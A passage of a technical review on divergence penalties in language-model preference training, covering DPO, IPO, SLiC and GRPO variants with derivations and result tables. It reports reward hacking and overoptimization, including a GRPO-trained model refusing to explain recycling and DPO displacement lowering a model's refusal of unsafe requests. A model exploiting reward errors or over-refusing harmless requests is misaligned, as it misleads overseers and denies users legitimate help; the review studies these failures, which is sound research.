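β · KL(π ‖ p) = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r̂] + β log Z,

and Z does not depend on the policy. For other divergences they come apart. In the three-response example at β = 1, a forward KL penalty puts 93.3% of the probability on flawed responses and a chi-squared penalty puts 0.0016% there. As measures of misfit, both lead to the target, which gives flawed responses 73.6%. Changing the misfit can't correct an overrated response, because the mistake is already in the target.

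The choice of divergence matters when the model can't match the target. Suppose the target gives "yes yes" and "no no" probability one half each, but the model must pick the two words independently. The forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), is smallest when the model gives each word probability one half, so half of its responses mix "yes" and "no". The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), is infinite for any model that mixes them, so the best model either always answers "yes yes" or always answers "no no". Jensen–Shannon has the same value, 0.43, for both the mixing model and the one that always gives the same answer. The labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking" fit forward and reverse KL here because the model is imitating a fixed target.

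### Other penalties in direct preference training

Wang and colleagues used divergences as penalties. They generalized Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At the optimum, the reward equals βf′(u) plus a constant, and the constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is therefore

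−log σ(βf′(u(y_w)) − βf′(u(y_l))).

With reverse KL this is the ordinary DPO loss. With forward KL the reward gap becomes β/u(y_l) − β/u(y_w). Suppose β = 1 and the gap is 3 points, which corresponds to a 95% preference. Under reverse KL, the preferred response's density ratio must be 20 times the rejected one's, whichever of them moved. Under forward KL, the rejected response must fall below a third of its reference probability, however likely the preferred one becomes. Under Jensen–Shannon, it must fall to about a twentieth. Under both forward KL and Jensen–Shannon, raising the preferred response's probability can add only a limited amount to the gap, because their slopes level off.

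Wang and colleagues ran their main test on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, sampling 25 responses to each test prompt. The table shows their results at temperature 1. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between responses to the same prompt, so a lower score means more varied responses. Distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that don't repeat.

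| Penalty | Preference accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| Alpha, α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| Alpha, α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

In the table, diversity rises as accuracy falls. Random guessing would score 50%, so the forward KL model had learned little about the preferences. A model that has learned little also stays close to the reference model it started from, which was probably more diverse. The table leaves out the reference model and has one row per divergence instead of a range of β, so we can't tell how much of the extra diversity comes from forward KL and how much from weaker training. Jensen–Shannon lost almost no accuracy,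 but its outputs were hardly more diverse.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and plotted reward against divergence from the reference model. The generalized DPO methods got more reward at the same divergence than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task. Entropy was lowest for reverse KL and highest for forward KL. The PPO baselines are doubtful, though. In one version, the printed formula subtracts βf(u) from the reward of each response the policy samples, but the f-divergence requires βf(u)/u. For forward KL, the printed term equals +β log u, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. If the code matches the formula, this error could explain the instability they report for this baseline.

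Neither test measured overoptimization. In the film review test, PPO's reward came from the same sentiment classifier that scored the results, so the proxy and true rewards were the same.

Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They prove that fine-tuning can raise the calibration error by at most 2√(2 · KL), and give similar bounds for other divergences. Calibration error can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative when the KL is above 0.125 nats. In their experiments, calibration error rose during training, and a larger β (they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9) limited the rise. These results are evidence for a stronger penalty, but they don't claim that any one divergence calibrates best.

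### The same penalties in reinforcement learning

Na, Na and colleagues (2026) compared six f-divergences and a penalty of their own in PPO, in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained Gemma-2B against a reward model on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, and tuned β for each penalty. GPT-4 then compared responses to 50 prompts, in five rounds. The table shows how often each model's response won.

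| Penalty | Summaries, against reference model | Summaries, against reverse KL | Dialogue, against reference model | Dialogue, against reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| Reverse KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Alpha, α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 52.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
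| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

On summaries, the ranking of the f-divergences roughly follows how their slopes grow. Chi-squared and reverse KL, whose slopes rise without limit, did best, and the four whose slopes level off did worse. This would be expected if the policy were exploiting the reward model, because a slope that levels off stops containing large reward errors. The pattern disappears in dialogue, where forward KL beat reverse KL, and chi-squared lost to reverse KL about two times in three. With 250 comparisons the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the large reversals are not noise. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, the dialogue models trained with reverse KL scored lowest, at 4.00, compared with 4.25 for forward KL and 4.26 for the alpha-divergence.

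Na and colleagues blame the poor summaries under forward KL and total variation on unstable training. The trainer estimates the penalty for each sampled token as f(u)/u, where f is the function that defines the divergence and u is the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. When u is 0.01, the estimate is −4.6 for reverse KL, 50 for total variation, 64 for Jensen–Shannon, 98 for chi-squared and 460 for forward KL. Such spikes make learning harder, and the f-divergences trained stably only within narrow ranges of β. But chi-squared has larger spikes than total variation, and training with it produced far better summaries, so instability can't be the whole explanation.

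These penalties are also sums over tokens, and the sum equals the divergence of the whole response only for reverse KL. If each of 100 tokens independently contributes a chi-squared of 0.05, the sum is 5, but the chi-squared of the whole response is 1.05^100 − 1, or about 130. The guarantees for whole-response chi-squared therefore don't apply to this experiment.

### Penalties that take meaning into account

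An f-divergence does not depend on what the responses mean. If the reference model would output "cat", a policy that outputs "kitten" instead is as far from it as one that outputs "table". The Wasserstein distance distinguishes these cases because it assigns a cost c(y, y′) to moving probability from one token to another. It equals the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into the other. Na and colleagues use the distance between the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the reference model, as the cost, so the policy that outputs "kitten" is closer to the reference model than the one that outputs "table".

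Computing the exact distance over a full vocabulary is too slow. Subtracting an entropy term from the quantity being minimized lets a simple algorithm find the solution by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. The algorithm yields one number φ(y) for each token, and the trainer subtracts βφ(y) from the reward, as it would subtract β log u for reverse KL. When the computation kept only the nearest neighbors of each token and the 128 most likely tokens in each distribution, training was only 2.5% slower than with reverse KL.

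The Wasserstein penalty had the highest win rates in both tasks, but its win rate against reverse KL fell to 53.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. A 7-billion-parameter CodeGemma model solved 8.79% of programming problems with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with reverse KL. The summary result also depends on the number of rescaling rounds used in the computation. The win rate against reverse KL was 32.8% with 5 rounds, 60.8% with 10, and 53.6% with 30, which should be the most accurate. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the approximation rather than the distance.

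There is a theoretical reason not to expect the Wasserstein penalty to protect much against reward errors. Without the entropy term and the shortcuts, moving probability from one token to another never adds more to the penalty than the largest distance between two tokens, however rare the new token was. A large enough reward error can therefore outweigh the penalty for any move. If every pair of different tokens were the same distance apart, the Wasserstein distance would be total variation times that distance. Na and colleagues also found their penalty more lenient than KL in training, though the two were closely correlated (0.917).

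The alpha-divergences in these experiments have the same limit. At α = 0.5 the divergence can never exceed 4, so an error worth more than 4β can pay for any amount of movement. They are closely related to two other families. For a single prompt, the Tsallis divergence of order q is

(E_{y∼π_ref}[u^q] − 1)/(q − 1),

which is q times the alpha-divergence with α = 1 − q. The Rényi divergence of order q is an increasing function of the Tsallis divergence of the same order, so a budget on any of the three converts into a budget on the others. All the alpha-divergences above have orders below 1, and they penalize large ratios less than KL does. Zhang and colleagues' Rényi penalties, which kept the proxy reward closer to the true one under artificially thick tails, had orders above 1.

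### A theory for training with fresh feedback

Wu and colleagues study how fast a learner approaches the penalized optimum when it can keep collecting new human comparisons. Their theorems cover reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the sum of chi-squared and reverse KL, but not pure chi-squared or total variation.

In each round, the first method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, refits the reward model, and adds a bonus to responses whose reward is still uncertain. The learner's total shortfall over T rounds grows at most like log T. Because the bonus takes a lot of computation, the second method replaces it with a sampling rule that directs most comparisons to responses where a reward error would change the policy most. The sampling weight is the reference probability multiplied by u for reverse KL, u² for forward KL and u(1 + u) for Jensen–Shannon,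 where u is the policy's probability divided by the reference probability. Reverse KL therefore samples from the policy. With forward KL, the learner oversamples the responses whose probability it has already raised most, which is where it is most likely to be wrong. Under the second method, the shortfall after T comparisons shrinks like 1/T once T is large enough.

Both results assume the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates, so enough comparisons will identify it. They describe a learner that can correct its reward model, so they don't apply when the proxy reward is fixed and wrong.

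### Fitting a target

Go and colleagues train the policy π with the reward −f′(π/p), which changes as π learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward has the same gradient as minimizing the f-divergence between π and p. The reward is p/π for forward KL and log(1 + p/π) − log 2 for Jensen–Shannon.

Go and colleagues compared forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen–Shannon on thirteen tasks, with models of 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Some targets forbid something, such as curse words, while others require summaries to be factually consistent or set the proportion of men and women mentioned. No divergence was best on every task, and they gave different trade-offs between alignment and diversity. Jensen–Shannon often struck a good balance, and it frequently beat forward KL by a wide margin, even when the result was measured by forward KL.

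A likely reason is that forward KL's rewards vary more. If one reference response in a thousand meets a requirement, forward KL initially gives that response a reward of 1,000 and all others 0, so the few sampled responses that meet the requirement dominate the gradient. Jensen–Shannon initially gives that response 6.2 and the others −0.7.

*f-PO* (Han, Jiang et al., 2025) applies the same idea to fixed preference pairs. It calls KL(p ‖ π) the reverse KL, whereas this report calls it the forward KL. The paper shows that DPO minimizes a forward KL misfit, although DPO's penalty toward the reference model is reverse KL. With only two responses per prompt, the misfit compares the model's predicted probability that y_w wins with the label, which *f-PO* softens from 1 to 1 − ε.

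The misfits differ most when the model strongly disagrees with a label. Suppose its implicit reward is 5 points lower for the preferred response than for the rejected one, and ε is 0.01. DPO's gradient with respect to that gap has size 0.99, close to its maximum. The reverse KL version, an existing method called EXO, has a gradient of size 0.06, so such pairs have little effect on training.

With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference model's in 57% of comparisons, against 83% for EXO and 84% for the best alpha-divergence. In dialogue the figures were 58%, 73% and 80.5%, and the best α was 0.1, close to reverse KL. Most of the gain over DPO therefore came from moving from forward to reverse KL. Han and colleagues took the DPO and EXO numbers from the paper that introduced EXO. They present α as controlling the trade-off between covering the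 target and concentrating on its peak, but their main results are win rates and benchmark scores, which measure only the alignment side of that trade-off.

On larger models, they replaced the density ratio with a version that leaves out the reference model and adjusts for length. Trained this way, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 45.3% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, against 44.7% for SimPO, the method that introduced this change. That loss does not use the reference model, so the result is not evidence about how to stay close to it.

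### Good responses against bad ones

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. The paper's divergence compares two distributions built from the policy's own samples, rather than comparing the policy with the reference model or a target. One distribution contains responses with above-average reward, weighted toward the highest, and the other contains those with below-average reward, weighted toward the lowest.

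Training aims to separate the two distributions. The loss still includes a log density ratio to the reference model, but in the idealized theory this term does little to keep the policy close to that model. Haldar and colleagues prove that, for every β and with the settings they recommend, each round of training leaves probability only on responses whose reward exceeds the previous round's average, and that the policy ends up on the responses with the highest reward. In the three-response example, the first round would give 99.999% good responses. The average reward after that round would be 1.00014, slightly above the reward of a good response, so the second round would give only flawed responses. Real training stops well short of this limit, but the theorem guarantees a higher proxy reward, which helps only if the proxy is right.

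When the reward is right, the method gives small gains. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, six divergences, each tested on six combinations of model and training data, ranked above GRPO in 30 of 36 comparisons. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on one of the datasets solved 60.6% of a standard set of 500 problems with GRPO and 61.9% with Jensen–Shannon.

Haldar and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests, using a learned reward model. GRPO did badly, and its 1.5-billion-parameter model refused even to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, which they interpret as reward hacking. On their average of safety and usefulness scores, which runs from 0 to 100, GRPO scored 16.8 and the new method scored between 26.8 and 35.0, depending on the divergence. Adding a loss on human preference pairs raised the new method's score to between 41.2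 and 55.4. But training on the pairs alone scored between 40.7 and 57.1, and scored higher than the mixture for four of the six divergences. With 7 billion parameters, the mixture scored higher for four of the six. The preference data therefore account for most of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't show that any divergence prevents reward hacking.

Among these experiments, the comparison by Na and colleagues comes closest to a test of reward hacking, because a separate judge scored policies trained on a learned reward. Its results on summaries are evidence against forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the alpha-divergence, and its results on dialogue are mixed. A proper test would plot the proxy reward and the true reward during training, for each divergence and a range of β. None of these experiments did that, so they have not shown that forward KL, Jensen–Shannon or an alpha-divergence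 reduces reward hacking. The only benefit they link to these divergences is greater diversity, which came with lower accuracy in the preference-pair tests. Calibration depended more on β than on the divergence. The experiments also did not test forward KL's guaranteed floor, which is the best theoretical reason to expect less forgetting.

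## What DPO and similar methods actually constrain

DPO starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a reverse KL penalty, but its loss contains no KL term. The loss uses the reference model only through the probabilities it assigns to the responses in the recorded preference pairs.

### Deriving the loss

Solving the reverse KL optimum, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), for the reward gives

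r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z(x), because it sums over every possible response, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability that a labeler prefers y_w to y_l becomes σ(βh), where

h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The gap h measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and minimizes −log σ(βh), averaged over the recorded pairs. The implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref).

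In theory, DPO and penalized reinforcement learning lead to the same policy. Tang, Guo and colleagues prove in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) that a policy minimizing the DPO loss is also the penalized optimum for a reward function that best fits the same comparisons. On this basis, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as "implicitly integrated" through the reference model. But the theorem concerns exact minimizers, assumes that one exists, and doesn't help when many reward functions fit the comparisons equally well.

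### What the loss depends on

In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) write the DPO preference probability as σ(β(z − γ)), where z is the policy's log odds of y_w against y_l and γ is the reference model's. The reference model therefore contributes one fixed number per pair. Training never samples from the policy, and it never computes or penalizes the KL.

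*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses near the reference ratio, but does not keep either probability near its reference value. If the policy made both responses a thousand times less likely, their ratio and the loss would stay the same.

In the penalized objective, β is the weight on the divergence, but in DPO it sets how large a gap h between the two responses' log density ratios best fits the labels. If a share p of labelers prefer y_w, the loss for that pair is smallest at h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. With p = 0.8 and β = 1, the gap is 1.39, so the preferred response's density ratio is four times the other's. With β = 0.1, the gap is 13.9 and the ratio is about a million times the other's. A larger β makes the best-fitting gaps smaller, which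 usually keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but only indirectly.

### When preferences are nearly certain

Two other direct preference methods, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), also minimize the average of f(βh) over the recorded pairs, each with a different convex function f. (The original SLiC also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.) The last two columns of the table show a one-pair example, in which the reference model gives two responses equal probability and the only label favors the first.

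| Method | f(βh) | Where it stops widening the gap | First response, β = 1 | First response, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−βh)) | Never | 100% | 100% |
| IPO (squared) | (βh − 1)² | At h = 1/β, and it narrows any wider gap | 73% | 52% |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βh) | At h = 1/β, but it leaves wider gaps alone | 73% | 52% |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, explains the difference between the first row and the others. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy never gives y_l, however large β is. Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but recorded ones often look that way. A pair with a single label has an observed preference of 0% or 100%, and if 80%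 of people prefer a response, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time.

Azar and colleagues also explain why ordinary RLHF is less affected. The best fit to the same data also requires infinite rewards in RLHF, but the reward model never reaches them because developers regularize it and it underfits. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats this explanation.

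The DPO row describes the result of unlimited training, and β affects how quickly a run approaches it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap h has magnitude β/(1 + e^(βh)), which shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts the two logits directly, and the learning rate times the number of steps is 1,000. The first response then has 99.95% of the probability at β = 1 but only 77% at β = 10. Training a thousand times longer at β = 10 would raise that to 87%. So a larger β works partly by slowing training, and some of the closeness to the reference model that people credit to the KL constraint comes from stopping early.

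Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved to the top response at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference when β was large. They used the Adam optimizer, which scales up its steps when gradients are small, so fading gradients slow it much less than they slow plain gradient descent.

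IPO avoids the infinite reward by changing the objective to the probability that the policy's response beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the data, minus τ times the reverse KL, where τ equals β/2 in the table's notation. Because this reward is a probability, it ranges from 0 to 1, and the density ratio of the optimal policy can't exceed e^(1/τ), which is 7.4 at τ = 0.5. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) likewise attributes DPO's over-optimization to its unbounded implicit reward, which can dominate the KL term.

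A fixed target gap has its own drawback, because it is the same for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss and still leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 7 nats, a policy with zero loss still favors it by 2, making it about seven times as likely as the preferred one.

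### A squared penalty on recorded pairs

Tang and colleagues worked out what penalty these losses do contain. Near the reference model the gap is small, and a Taylor expansion gives

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h².

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards widening the gap. The third term is a penalty, proportional to the average squared gap over the recorded pairs, that pulls the model toward the reference model.

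The reverse KL has a closely related form. Draw two responses independently from the current policy, and let a and b be their log density ratios. The gradient of (a − b)²/4, with the draws held fixed, is (a − b)(∇a − ∇b)/2. The average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero, so the cross terms vanish and what remains is the average of a∇a, which is the gradient of the reverse KL. (Tang and colleagues print ½ where the correct factor is ¼, which doesn't affect their point.)

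Both penalties therefore push squared gaps toward zero, but they use different pairs. The KL penalty uses pairs sampled from the current policy, so if the policy starts to favor a new response, that response soon appears in the samples and the penalty acts on it. The penalty in DPO or IPO uses a fixed set of pairs collected before training.

Tang and colleagues built an example to show that the squared penalty and the KL can behave differently. The reference distribution is a mixture of three bell curves, the data come from a mixture of three narrower ones, and the policy is the reference distribution shifted sideways. Only the size of the shift can vary. Both penalties are zero when the shift is zero, but the squared penalty also has local minima at shifts far from zero, where gradient descent could stop with a large KL.

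They then trained a 700-million-parameter model on the Reddit summarization data and measured both the KL and the squared penalty. The two rose together when β was large, but not when β was small and the policy moved far from the reference model. Where they rose together, the squared penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues concluded that the KL varied much more, which could cause instability. But both ranges span a factor of 100, so the measurements show that the KL was about ten times as large as the squared penalty, not that it was harder to control.

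The expansion also predicts that a loss regularizes more strongly at a given β when the ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| is larger. The ratio is 1 for IPO and ½ for DPO, so DPO should need twice the β to stay equally close to the reference model. For SLiC the ratio is 0, because the hinge loss is linear near h = 0.

In the experiments, the behavior of f at large gaps mattered more than this ratio. At large β, IPO and a variant that doesn't act on wide gaps had the lowest KL, followed by SLiC and then DPO. An exponential loss, e^(−βh), has the same ratio as IPO but keeps widening the gap however large it gets, and its KL was close to DPO's. At small β the losses hardly differed. With β tuned for each loss, they also reached similar win rates at similar KL, so the choice of loss mostly changes the effect of a given β.

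### Many policies with the same loss

The squared penalty applies only to responses in the dataset, which are a tiny share of what a model can write. The summarization dataset has about 92,000 pairs, so it contains at most about 184,000 distinct responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues prove this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adapting earlier work by Hejna and colleagues. Let v be the vector of log density ratios, with one entry for each combination of prompt and response. For each recorded pair i, let q_i be a vector with +1 at the preferred response, −1 at the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss is the sum of f(β q_i · v) over the pairs. Adding a vector w to v leaves the loss unchanged whenever q_i · w = 0 for every pair.

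Infinitely many minimizers then put probability on responses missing from the data if some nonzero w of this kind involves only recorded responses and every prompt has at least one missing response. The proof uses w to lower the probability of a recorded response, then gives the freed probability to the missing ones, which no q_i involves.

The first condition always holds, because lowering the log-probabilities of all recorded responses to a prompt by the same amount leaves the differences between them unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call it the harder condition and suggest that conflicting preferences can satisfy it. Conflicting preferences matter instead because they give the DPO loss a finite minimum, which it lacks with a single one-sided pair.

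Their example has one prompt, three possible responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. Suppose the reference model gives each response a third of the probability. The DPO loss is smallest when y₁ and y₂ have equal probability, and the probability of y₃ doesn't matter:

| Policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | DPO loss over both pairs | Reverse KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
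| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 1.39 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Approaching (0, 0, 1) | 1.39 | Approaching 1.10 |

The losses are equal for every β. Rafailov and colleagues list (0, 0, 1) itself as a minimizer, but the loss is undefined there because both log ratios are minus infinity, so a policy can only approach that point. If y₃ had a reference probability of one in a million, the KL in the last row would approach 13.8 nats and the loss would still be 1.39.

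Azar and colleagues show in an appendix that IPO has the same problem. In their example with three responses, the data compare only two, and any policy with the right ratio between the probabilities of those two is a global minimum. Their proof that IPO has a unique optimum assumes that the data distribution covers every response the reference model can give. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also states IPO's optimum for the case where sampling gives every response some probability.

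One of their experiments seems to contradict this. They report that, on the same two contradictory labels, DPO pushes the third response's probability toward zero at every β, regardless of the reference model. The loss as printed can't do that, because it doesn't depend on the third response's logit. Perhaps the data behind their plot included a comparison that the third response lost, which would fit their description of a response that never wins.

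Ordinary RLHF starts with the same missing information, but its KL penalty grows if the policy drifts toward unfamiliar responses. DPO does not penalize this drift unless it also changes the gaps on recorded pairs.

The proof shows which policies minimize the loss, but not which of them training will find. In the contradictory example, the reference model is already a minimizer, so training that starts there can't lower the loss by changing the model. In a real model, where the probability goes depends on the starting point and how the network shares parameters.

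Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on a small tree instead of a language model. A recurrent network makes three successive choices with three options each, giving 27 possible paths. They first trained it to imitate three of the paths, then applied each method separately to a single comparison between two of those three, with β at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. All three methods moved much of the probability onto paths that appeared in neither stage, usually concentrating it on a few of them. The probability of the paths in the training data often fell.

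In one DPO run the preferred path kept much of its probability, but three repeats with the same settings spread the probability differently, which fits a loss with many equally good solutions. Rafailov and colleagues used a single comparison to exaggerate the problem, so the experiment shows the mechanism but not how large the effect is in a language model. It also shows that IPO's fixed target gap, which solves the problem of near-certain preferences, doesn't constrain the rest of the distribution.

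### Why preferred responses become less likely

Several teams have noticed that the probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training, along with that of the rejected ones. Part of the explanation is simple. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before applying DPO. If that model matches their distribution, then the average log density ratio over preferred responses is approximately

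E_{y∼π_ref}[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This average log ratio is minus the forward KL, so it starts at zero and cannot rise above it. For example, suppose the preferred data contain two responses equally often, and the reference model gives each 50%, which is the best possible fit. If training shifts the policy to 60% and 40%, the average log ratio falls to −0.02. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose and then fell as the average moved away from zero, and concluded that some decrease is necessary for improvement.

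The identity doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied where it goes in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which calls the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement and that can be answered with a single token. After one pass of supervised training on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt at a time. The table gives the probability of the preferred token at the start and at its lowest point in training, averaged over ten prompts.

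| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability | Notable gains besides close variants of the preferred token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

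When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as the same word in lower case. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to words with the opposite meaning. Models that had skipped the supervised stage behaved similarly, as did models trained with IPO. The forward KL argument therefore can't be the whole explanation, and neither can conflicts between training examples, since there was only one example.

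Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a network turns its hidden state into token probabilities. Each token has a fixed-length vector, its unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. To raise the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never", a gradient step moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, and whatever the two vectors share cancels out in the subtraction.

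An invented example in two dimensions shows the result. Let the vectors be (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes", where the first coordinate is negative for refusals. The step direction is the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, (1, −1). It changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +1. If the starting probabilities are 85%, 5% and 10%, a step of size 2 leaves "No" with 13%, "Never" with 0.01% and "Yes" with 87%. The logit gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 4, which is what DPO trains for. The reverse KL is 1.6 nats, mainly because "Yes", which isn't in the pair, became more likely.

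For longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states as if training could adjust each one freely, and derive a similarity score for each preference pair. They sum the hidden states the model produces while reading each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The theory predicts more displacement for pairs with higher scores, meaning more similar responses. On two standard preference datasets, the score identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures did not.

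"Unintentional Unalignment" also showed that displacement can undo safety training. DPO training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores before training prevented this collapse, and it worked better than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred responses directly.

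## Measured overoptimization in direct preference methods

The loss of a direct preference method doesn't determine how probability changes outside the recorded pairs, so only experiments can show how much quality a language model loses when it drifts from its reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* contains the first systematic measurement. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each combination of model and method, for a total of 63 runs. Each run started from a model fine-tuned on summaries and made one pass through about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with human-written ones, and the policy's win rate stood in for the true reward.

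### Rise and fall within one pass through the data

For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the reverse KL from the reference model grew. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern in policies optimized against a reward model, but here there was no separate reward model to exploit.

The fall often began very early. In runs with a small β, and so a wide divergence budget, the policy was at its best after a quarter of the data and got worse while the KL went on rising. At the batch size of 128, a quarter of the data is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up during the first 150. Rafailov and colleagues saved only four intermediate checkpoints per run, so the exact peak could lie somewhat to either side. (One of their captions, on the two smaller models, ties the early peak to a low KL budget instead. The version in the main text makes more sense, since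 a small β lets the policy move further.)

DPO and SLiC behaved alike. IPO ended at a lower KL for the same β and declined less, as expected from its fixed target gap. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones and passed its peak almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This suggests that overoptimization shrinks with scale, but the range of sizes is narrow, and a decline that doesn't appear at these seven values of β might appear at a smaller one.

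They also fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n sampling, did about as well. The data therefore support the square root of the KL as the measure of distance but don't show which of the two formulas is better. The fitted constants of the two studies aren't comparable, because a win rate can't exceed 100%, unlike a reward score.

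### Why the usual statistics miss the peak

Neither the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward nor the loss was a reliable way to detect the decline without a judge. For DPO and SLiC, how often the implicit reward ranked a pair of responses correctly had little or no relation to the win rate. For IPO the relation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no more informative, so stopping when it stops improving would not find the peak win rate.

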